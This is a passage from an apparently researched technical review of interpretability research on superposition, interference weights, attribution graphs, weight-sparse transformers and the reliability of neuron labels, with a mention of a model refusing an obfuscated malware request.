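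In this simple model, one could find most of the real connections by keeping the large weights. In a harder version, the target was ReLU(Ax + v), where A was a sparse random matrix that connected features within eight separate blocks, and the network used different weights to compress the features and to read them out. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. This version was also artificial, in that each feature was active on 30% of inputs, so about 38 were active at once, and the desired pattern disappeared when the network was trained to convergence.

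Olah and colleagues give two definitions of an interference weight:

- **Difference from an ideal weight.** Imagine giving every feature its own dimension and optimising the connections directly. The interference weight is the difference between the observed virtual weight and this ideal one.
- **Effect on the loss.** Remove one virtual weight and measure the change in the loss. If the loss rises, the weight is real. If it stays the same or falls, the weight is interference.

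The definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 1 and compression has shrunk it to 0.7, the interference is −0.3 under the first definition. Under the second, the whole weight is real if removing it raises the loss. The second definition also depends on the data used to measure the loss. A connection between two features that almost never occur together may have no measurable effect on average but still cause a large error when they do.

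Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, because ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections and the researcher would have to optimise or remove each one. Olah and colleagues therefore tried signs of a real weight that take less computation to check, including its size, its average effect and how often it has an effect. These signs were better at finding the connections that mattered most to the loss than at finding every real connection. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a search for interference weights in a trained model.

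Interference weights make the intended circuit harder to describe, but the network still computes with them. Olah and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers might be able to ignore these weights, but add that this claim needs serious scrutiny. Their toy model with correlated features gives one reason for caution. It had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never occurred together, so training did not penalise errors on inputs that combined them. The connections between the sets varied more than those within them, and some had very large negative values. A prediction of behaviour on inputs that combined the sets would have to account for these connections.

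### The dispute over compressed computation

Reconstructing features is easier than computing new ones, and researchers have disagreed about whether training leads networks to compute in superposition. The dispute began with a toy model by Braun and colleagues (2025), in which 50 ReLU neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. A network that computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the other 50 would have an average squared error of 0.0833 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error and seemed to treat all 100 features alike.

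In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended part of the task. The original network gave each feature a random direction in 1,000 dimensions and included a residual connection that passed the inputs straight through. Because the random directions overlapped slightly, this connection mixed a little of every feature into the others. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting this mixture, without computing more than 50 ReLUs. The task was equivalent to learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where M contained the overlaps.

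When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixture lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it without the mixture. The advantage increased with the size of M up to a point. These results are strong evidence that the lower loss came from the mixture, although Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the network worked. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs.

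In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), the latter of whom had also worked on the earlier critique, found conditions under which the network did compute all 100 functions. They removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1. Under the fourth power, it adds a hundred times as much. The change therefore favours small errors on every feature over large errors on half of them.

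With squared error, the network still learned 50 of the 100 features and ignored the rest. When the loss used the fourth power of the error instead, the network learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best baseline without superposition. Each feature activated a particular set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to ten to twelve such sets. To test whether these sets encoded the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output switched to the second feature. The network also made its outputs systematically too small, which limited how much an active feature leaked into the outputs of inactive ones.

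Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar difference in 400 small networks. After training with squared error, the average squared interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum, even with the best linear readout. After training with the fourth power of the error, it was almost exactly at the minimum. Fourth-power training also increased the number of features that could be active at once while a linear readout with a threshold still guaranteed correct detection. That number reached about ten in the widest networks, which had 400 neurons. But the advantage over an untrained random code shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks widened. These figures are for the worst combination of features and strengths, not typical inputs.

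The dispute is therefore mostly about which conditions produce computation in superposition, and the original experiment is no longer good evidence for it. Squared error does not always prevent it, since the earlier absolute-value network shared neurons under that loss. Unlike the compressed-computation network, that network had a bias and a ReLU on its output, which could remove some interference. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the correct next token. Neither the squared-error result nor the fourth-power result directly shows what that objective produces.

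### From small networks to language models

Experiments on toy models show that ordinary training can produce overlapping features and that the overlaps can cause errors on combinations of features. Researchers can also use toy models to check their methods, because the correct answers are known. If a method cannot separate real weights from interference in a network with 128 known features, there is little reason to think it can do so in a language model.

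Experiments on small networks cannot establish that a language model has features of the same kind, because the researcher supplies the features as separate numbers. Their results also depend on how many features there are, how many are active at once, how they are correlated and how heavily the loss penalises each error, and these choices have no agreed counterpart in natural text. Changing the correlations can turn interference from an error into useful evidence, and changing the exponent in the loss can determine whether features share neurons. Most of these networks also have only one or two layers, so they provide little evidence about whether errors grow or disappear over dozens of layers.

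Some predictions extend to larger models. Shi and colleagues discuss a toy model in which loss is inversely proportional to width when features overlap strongly. In open-weight language models, the width-dependent part of the loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. But that analysis treated each token as a feature and examined overlaps only in the final layer, which produces the next-token probabilities. The match is consistent with interference limiting performance in that layer, but it does not show that interference causes the loss elsewhere in the model.

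The main uncertainty for capability tests is which toy model a language model resembles on a given input. Single-feature tests could miss errors if the active features are mostly unrelated, and could miss abilities if the features are correlated, as "Beatles" is with the words around it. Both could happen in the same language model, since Prieto and colleagues' networks used interference to help with some words and filtered it out for others.

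## Interference measured inside a trained language model

Experiments on toy models leave open whether a network trained on ordinary text has interference weights, the connections that exist only because directions overlap. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a transformer on English text and computer code and found some. The model is small enough to analyse in detail, with a single layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and about 2.9 million parameters. It is also weak. On new text, it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3%, compared with 0.02% for guessing evenly among the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary. This corresponds to a loss of 3.38 nats per token, where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token.

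### Expanding the model into virtual weights

Each input token adds a vector of 256 numbers to the transformer's residual stream. The last step takes the inner product of the stream with another 256-number vector for each possible next token, which gives that token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The inner product of an input vector and an output vector is therefore the weight from one token to the logit of another. It is called a virtual weight because it is not itself a parameter of the model. With 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions on the input side and 4,096 tokens on the output side, there are about 21 million of these virtual weights. The model cannot set them independently because it computes each one from vectors with only 256 entries.

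The MLP layer needs an extra step because its neurons tend to be polysemantic. Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the layer using units that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret. Its 4,096 units stand in for features. The expanded model then has six families of virtual weights:

| From | To | Millions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Output token | 21.0 |
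| Current token or position | Transcoder unit | 21.0 |
| Transcoder unit | Output token | 16.8 |
| Earlier token or position, through an attention head | Output token | 83.9 |
| Earlier token or position, through an attention head | Transcoder unit | 83.9 |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Attention score | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters. With a correction term for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

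### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored these weights in two ways. The first score, effectiveness, estimates how far the output probabilities would shift without the weight. For a weight that adds an amount a to the logit of a token with final probability p, effectiveness is the average of ½a²p(1 − p) over the training text. A large weight can therefore have very little effect if the token it promotes is never a plausible continuation.

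Suppose one weight adds 3 to the logit of a token that ends up with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 0.5 to the logit of a token that ends up with a probability of 0.3. On those inputs, the formula gives about 0.00045 for the first weight and 0.026 for the second. The second weight is one-sixth the size of the first but has about 58 times the effect.

Helpfulness is the loss-based measure from the 2025 toy models, averaged over text: it is positive if removing the weight raises the loss and negative if removing it lowers the loss. For the same kind of weight, removal changes the loss by

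ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᵃ)), plus a if the promoted token is the correct one.

When a is positive, the logarithm is negative, so a weight that promotes a token that is never correct can only do harm. In the example, removing the second weight would raise the loss by 0.37 nats when its token is correct and lower it by 0.13 when it is not, so the weight helps on balance if the token is correct more than about a quarter of the time. Most of the model's weights likewise help on some tokens and hurt on others, and finding out which effect is larger takes a great deal of text. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every weight, using about 537 million tokens. They measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples, using a billion tokens for the samples.

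### ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text includes some academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete the neurotransmitter name ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". Three paths contribute to this prediction: the direct path from the current token and its position, the path through attention, and the path through the MLP layer. The direct path adds most to the logit of "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION", which would make ACETYLCHOLINATION. Someone who examined only one path would therefore predict the wrong token. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly high on all three.

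In the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training set, so the weight can only increase the loss. It does little damage because the other paths lower the logit of "utions" enough to keep its probability very small. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case continuations.

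Turner and colleagues attribute the "utions" weight to superposition because nothing would make it large if training could adjust each virtual weight separately. This inference is fairly strong, and it does not depend on the transcoder or on how features are defined, because both ends of the connection are tokens in the model's vocabulary. But averages over the training text do not show what the weight would do on an unusual input where the other paths failed to suppress that token.

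### Why a large weight may mean little

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Sometimes the largest weights were also the important ones. A transcoder unit for Chinese text connected most strongly to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these connections were helpful. Another unit responded mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promoted tokens in Arabic script. Ranking its weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

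A third unit shows that weights can mislead even when each one is accurate. It fires on line breaks within repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, which alone would suggest that it tracks how far along the text is. But position also reaches the unit through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Their sum is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the amount needed to activate the unit.

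This unit's most important weights are negative ones from spaces and other whitespace tokens. Attention to earlier tokens such as "public" provides evidence that the text is code, which is about equally strong at a space and at a line break. The negative weights mean that a space would need more evidence to make the unit fire, so it fires only at line breaks. Reading these weights one at a time would give the wrong account of when the unit fires, because their effect depends on the evidence that attention provides at the same time.

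### How much of the model can be removed

Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of guessing with equal probability for every token, so these increases are 0.2% and 1.4% of that difference. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more. Performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights remained, roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

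The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, chosen to include many of the most effective, the strongest helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective had almost no influence on the loss.

A second, purely random sample of 7,765 weights is evidence that removing the interference would not leave a small, readable model. In that sample, 47.6% of weights had positive mean helpfulness, and even the share that was statistically distinguishable from zero was in the tens of percent. The expanded model therefore has tens of millions of helpful weights, many more than the original has parameters. Most of them contribute so little that removing them has almost no effect on performance, which is why the pruning results look better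 than this count. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample would take only 2.4% of the weights, or about eight million across the whole model, while keeping 99% would take about 45 million.

In the same sample, the harmful weights' effects on the loss add up to about a thirteenth of the helpful weights' effects, which gives a rough idea of how much harm interference does on ordinary text. This probably understates the harm, since a weight that helps on average counts as entirely helpful even if overlap makes it harmful on many tokens. The effect of removing many weights together may also differ from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out that a complete causal account of n components would require testing every subset of them, or 2ⁿ runs of the model.

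Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the units, and that a better way of ranking weights would not help much. A model can have dense connections between individual tokens but sparse ones between broader categories. For example, a single connection from "tokens that end words" to "tokens that begin words" might replace many connections between particular tokens. If so, some of the helpful weights they counted are parts of a simpler rule.

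### What one layer leaves out

The model's simplicity made the measurements possible but limits what they imply about larger models. Most transformers normalise the residual stream, rescaling it before each component uses it. This model does not, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. In an ordinary transformer, the strength of each connection also depends on everything else in the stream. Like most of the toy models, this model is also too shallow to show how errors develop across layers.

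Some of the transcoder's units were still polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably were too, so some weights may look confusing because they connect units that mix several features. Training also stopped while the loss was still falling, and longer training might have changed the pattern of interference weights, as it did in the 2025 toy models. The finding that interference weights exist in a trained transformer is much more secure than any estimate of how common they are in large ones.

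Evidence from a larger model is less direct. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examined virtual weights between transcoder units in an 18-layer language model. Many of even the largest positive weights connected units that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. These connections probably have no effect on ordinary text, as one would expect of interference weights. But some might be useful on rare text that the sample missed, and the paper did not measure how these connections affect the loss.

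### Explaining one prompt at a time

Explaining a single prompt instead of the whole model avoids most unused weights. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had already done this with attribution graphs, both for the 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained a transcoder whose units could write to several later layers, ran a prompt, and drew a graph of the units that were active on it. The strength of the direct connection between two units is the first unit's activation multiplied by the virtual weight, so it is zero when the first unit is inactive, however large the weight is. Their largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million units, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

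In one example, Haiku added 36 and 59. Some units tracked the approximate size of the sum and others its last digit, and together they produced 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the units for a final 6 in the first number, the answer changed to 98, as though the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the units for a final 9 gave 91, though by the same pattern, adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The graph identified the units that mattered, but it was not enough to fully predict the effect of suppressing them.

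Attribution graphs retain interference between co-active features. If two unrelated units are both active and their directions overlap, the connection between them stays in the graph because it affects the computation on that prompt. But the graph contains no information about units that only other prompts would activate. Even with graphs from a hundred tests, a new combination of features could introduce connections that appear in none of them.

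A general account has to return to the virtual weights, including the unused ones. Ameisen and colleagues tried multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two units it connects were active together. For a unit that promotes the names of games, this lowered the ranking of many unrelated connections. However, the method also hides connections that prevent a unit from firing. The better such a connection works, the less often its two units are active together, and the more it looks like interference. Limiting the analysis to units active on addition problems gave a mostly readable set of connections, but only for addition.

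The graphs also leave out parts of the computation on the prompt itself. They treat the tokens each attention head reads as given, so they cannot explain behaviour that depends on how those tokens are selected. They normally omit inactive units, even when suppressing one of them determined the answer. The transcoder also makes errors, which were severe for a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but the graph showed nearly nothing except unexplained error on the scrambled words, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal. A transcoder can also reproduce the right activations by the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model of known logical operations, where the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps.

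### Training a model with fewer connections

Another response is to prevent unwanted connections from forming. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a feature across many channels. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about this work, calls the method a simple way to be sure there are no interference weights. That holds if each neuron and channel represents one feature, but Gao and colleagues found that some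 of those they checked did not.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task while every other component was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss, and the one for quotation marks had nine connections. Deleting a task's circuit alone severely damaged performance on that task.

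Gao and colleagues used one of these circuits to predict a failure. The model decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make a nested list look like a flat one, and the complete model did fail on longer lists. Tests on short lists would have shown that the model could match brackets, but not that it would fail when the lists grew longer.

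For a fixed total number of parameters, sparser models had simpler circuits but a higher loss. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They also considered sparse models extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. To understand an existing model this way, an auditor would have to connect it to a sparse one, and Gao and colleagues' attempts to do this were preliminary.

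Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but several results suggested that the circuits were not what the models used. The search even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit needed about 30 components, compared with about ten for choosing the right pronoun. Some components also functioned differently in the circuit than in the complete model.

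The most serious problem for prediction came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit could then succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the searches found a circuit that followed this rule, which reproduced the model's behaviour on the sentences used in the search but gave the wrong pronoun almost every time when the genders were the same.

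Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. The search removes as many components as possible while keeping the loss low, which it can do by changing how the remaining components work. Drori also set removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their averages, and acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this search by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To pass their test, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it only everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. On new text, 15%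 of the sampled nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed, as did 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models. The figures were 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small public language model. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual connections easier to understand, though at least 85% of the sampled nonzero weights in each sparse model had no rule that reliably passed.

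## Studies of the inputs that make single neurons fire

Researchers were labelling single neurons long before Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim wrote rules for single weights, and the method has changed little. A researcher runs a large collection of texts or images through the network, records one neuron's activation on each, and examines the inputs with the highest activations. If the top ten are all about songs, the researcher labels the neuron a song neuron. With image models, researchers can instead use optimisation to adjust an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. Olah and colleagues examined the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 this way.

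The ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly, out of 600,000, are less than 0.002% of the inputs and show only the top of the neuron's range. Later layers also receive its moderate activations, so a label based on those ten sentences is a guess about nearly everything the neuron does. Interference can also distort the list. Suppose a neuron responds to one feature at strength 1, and two other features each add 0.3 because their directions overlap with the direction it responds to. Texts with all three features score 1.6 and rank above texts with only the first, so the researcher may name the neuron after the wrong feature.

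### One unit, four collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether a label still fits when the dataset changes. They studied a language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and treated each position in the vector as a unit. They fed the model 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each unit they examined, they looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

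The Quora questions that activated unit 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters handling small objects, such as a business card taken out of a pocket. A researcher could have confidently labelled the unit from any one of these lists, but could not have used that label to predict the other two.

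Other units behaved similarly to unit 221. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from 25 randomly chosen units, compared with 14% of the random sets. On average, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the test with 33 random directions in the same space, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of them. A clear pattern among the top sentences was therefore not evidence that the direction represented anything in particular.

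They traced the illusion to three causes. The four collections occupy different regions of the model's space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction are different in each. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so those at the edge of a region tend to resemble one another whichever direction the researcher picks. Finally, some annotators saw patterns more readily than others, with one finding an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

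Some meaning carried over between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's value rose. Within any one collection, between 23% and 30% of unit-token pairs showed this pattern, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, though chance would produce almost none.

These units are coordinates of the model's final output vector, not neurons in its MLP layers. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to mean something. The residual stream has no such step for its coordinates, so it is unsurprising that these units looked no more meaningful than random directions. The result is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than about the method of reading the sentences that activate a unit most, which has the same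 weakness wherever researchers use it.

### Starting from the feature

Researchers can also start with a feature and look for the neurons that track it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* with sparse probes, linear classifiers that may use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe uses only the single most useful neuron. If it does well, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature, but if the probe needs several neurons, the feature is probably spread among them. The study covered more than 100 features, including languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people, in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

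In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to track broad properties of the context, such as whether the text was Python code. In the early layers, specific phrases such as "social security" were represented across several neurons, each of which also fired on many unrelated phrases. Together, such neurons can still identify a phrase precisely. If three neurons each fire on 5% of phrases, independently of one another, all three fire together on one phrase in 8,000.

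The early-layer result is among the better evidence for superposition in language-model neurons, but it does not necessarily imply much interference. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so features for different phrases are not active at the same token and their overlap does little harm. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the weights with those of toy models, where shared neurons tend to have large input weights and negative biases. This indirect evidence suggests that the first quarter of the MLP layers used substantially more superposition than the rest. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average. As models grew, some features gained a neuron of their own and others split into finer features, but many hardly changed.

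The result of a sparse probe depends on the examples used, as does a list of the sentences that most activate a neuron. Suppose a researcher wants to find a neuron that responds to politicians. If the contrasting examples are all names of other people, the probe may select a neuron that responds to anything political, including "The Democratic Party". If they are random words, it may select a neuron that responds to people in general.

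Gurnee and colleagues used precision and recall to detect mismatches between a neuron and its label. Precision is the share of a probe's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the probe detects. High recall with low precision can mean that the neuron responds to several unrelated features or to something broader than the label. High precision with low recall can mean that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French. They did not claim to have proved that any neuron responds to only one feature, and wrote that conclusive statements of this kind "remain methodologically out of reach". Such a proof would require ruling out every other input that might make the neuron fire.

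### Low scores in 2023

Examining thousands of neurons by hand takes too long, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 received excerpts of text with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real values.

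The researchers applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and slightly more than 1,000, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the project, says about 1.7% of the neurons, or some 5,200, are interpretable by the team's most generous measure. The count therefore varies about fivefold depending on the measure.

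*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited these explanations and found that even those for the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons were far from faithful. OpenAI had warned that an explanation only describes a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. It gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences. The inputs that make the neuron fire would not be enough to show which.

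Neurons also scored low in a human evaluation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored neurons for readability on a rubric with a maximum of 14 points. The median neuron scored zero, which according to Cammarata means the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

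Bricken and colleagues suspected that superposition was making single neurons respond to unrelated inputs, and they used sparse autoencoders to separate the superposed features. They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so that neurons could not combine to represent a feature. Single neurons in these models still responded to several unrelated kinds of input, so removing superposition did not make them interpretable.

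Training can favour a neuron that fires on more than one feature, even without superposition. In a simple example, four equally common features, A to D, never occur together and each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

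### What a neuron's firing and silence tell a tester

Suppose an auditor uses a neuron that fires on hacking text to check whether a model is drawing on its knowledge of cyberattacks. In a dataset where half the texts are about hacking, the neuron fires on 90% of those texts and 1% of the others, so about 99% of its firings are correct. In ordinary use, the neuron fires at the same rates on each kind of text, but only one text in 1,000 is about hacking. Out of 100,000 texts, it fires on 90 of the 100 about hacking and 999 of the others, so only about 8% of its firings are correct.

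Ordinary use may also include kinds of text that the dataset lacked. An auditor who had labelled Bricken and colleagues' neuron using only English prose might have called it a dialogue neuron and had no reason to expect it to fire on Korean.

The neuron may also be silent when the feature is present. The model may represent the feature with several neurons, or the chosen neuron may cover only part of it, as with French nouns. Interference can also silence the right neuron, as in the pentagon, where two features that were active together both read zero. An auditor who had tested the feature only in texts without the interfering features would then wrongly conclude that the feature was absent.

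### A second look at InceptionV1

The studies of 2021 to 2023 helped persuade much of the field that neurons were the wrong thing to study. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this conclusion was a mistake. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Much of Cammarata's case rests on InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had since devised to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the new versions easy to interpret. He attributes the original result to design problems that overloaded the later layers and to weak tools that made those layers look harder to interpret than they were.

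He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons led networks to combine unrelated features, the small versions should have had the most confusing neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for particular kinds.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, describes a more extreme test. Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to circular shapes.

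The ten-neuron result does little to decide between the two accounts, because both predict readable neurons in a layer that represents features as common in images as curves and circles. The toy models put features into superposition only when the features were sparse. When the models lacked room for common features, they dropped the less important ones. The last-layer result is harder to reconcile with the superposition account, because particular kinds of object are rare in any set of images.

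Cammarata also reinterprets the two famous examples. The images that Olah and colleagues generated for the cat-and-car neuron had shown no shape common to both. Cammarata thinks that the optimisation procedure had exploited shortcuts, and that whiskers and fur appeared in the generated images because cats and dogs are so common in the training images. He changed the procedure so that the generated images activated the network more as real images do, and he also looked at what suppressed the neuron most. On this evidence, the neuron responds to V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the spray from fireboats, while round shapes suppress it.

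The other example is the circuit in which a car signal seemed to spread into dog neurons. After tracing signals through the circuit and removing parts of it, Cammarata concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to any symmetrical object that faces the camera. They pass on the information that the car is facing forwards, which both the car and the dog circuits in later layers use. Cammarata says that he and his colleagues found no other circuit of this kind, and that he knows of no other published example.

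If he is right, the two best-known cases of unrelated features sharing neurons were ordinary, coherent neurons with bad labels. That would weaken the historical argument for superposition, but anyone who had relied on the labels would still have been misled. For example, a monitor for cats built on the first neuron would also flag fireboats.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata acknowledges that many neurons respond to an odd assortment of things. He explains most of the remaining cases by recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new triggers during training by extending the ones it already has. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 gives an example with images, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in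 flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

If a neuron's triggers are combined through superposition, only because they rarely occur together, many other combinations would work equally well, and knowing one trigger barely helps a tester predict the others. If each trigger instead developed from an earlier one, a tester could start from a known trigger and try related inputs. For example, someone who had found "diy" might well try "do it yourself". A longer chain would be much harder to guess without records from training.

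The neuron's activation alone does not show whether "iy" or "do it yourself" caused it, so a later layer needs information from other neurons to distinguish them.

It is also easy to invent a path between two triggers after the fact. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in most random directions, and a reader who can connect rapeseed to broccoli in four steps could probably connect many unrelated pairs. Watching a neuron during training is a stronger test because it shows whether the intermediate triggers appeared, and in what order. Cammarata did this while retraining the original InceptionV1 design, which still produced messy deep layers. He followed the least readable neurons he could find and reports that they began responding to plausibly related inputs. Showing how often this happens would take a larger, blinded comparison.

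### Ninety per cent of poles

The essay's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Each of its neurons multiplies two readings together, so its activation can be positive or negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and treats it separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

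Counting poles makes the figures look better than counting neurons would, because a neuron with one function at each pole can still have two different functions. The remaining 2–4% of poles is also a large number. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so the remainder would be 40,000 to 80,000.

Cammarata says that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations. The strongest activations of one neuron concern the Titanic, while weaker ones involve sea voyages in general and steam engines of the period. A reader might count these as one job or several, depending on how strict they are. The tool he used could also find too many jobs because it looked only at earlier text. It missed that some apparently unrelated activations of the Titanic neuron occurred where the next word was "boat". In small sets that he examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary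 mixtures if he considered only strong activations. He included a single score mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he advises against treating it as precise.

Strong activations are the right evidence for identifying a neuron's main function. Interference, however, consists largely of small unwanted contributions, and according to the theory of random directions, many of these can add up to an error. A neuron could have one clear function when it fires strongly and still give misleading readings when it fires weakly. A high share of readable poles therefore limits the possible amount of arbitrary mixing among strong activations, but provides much less evidence about weak ones.

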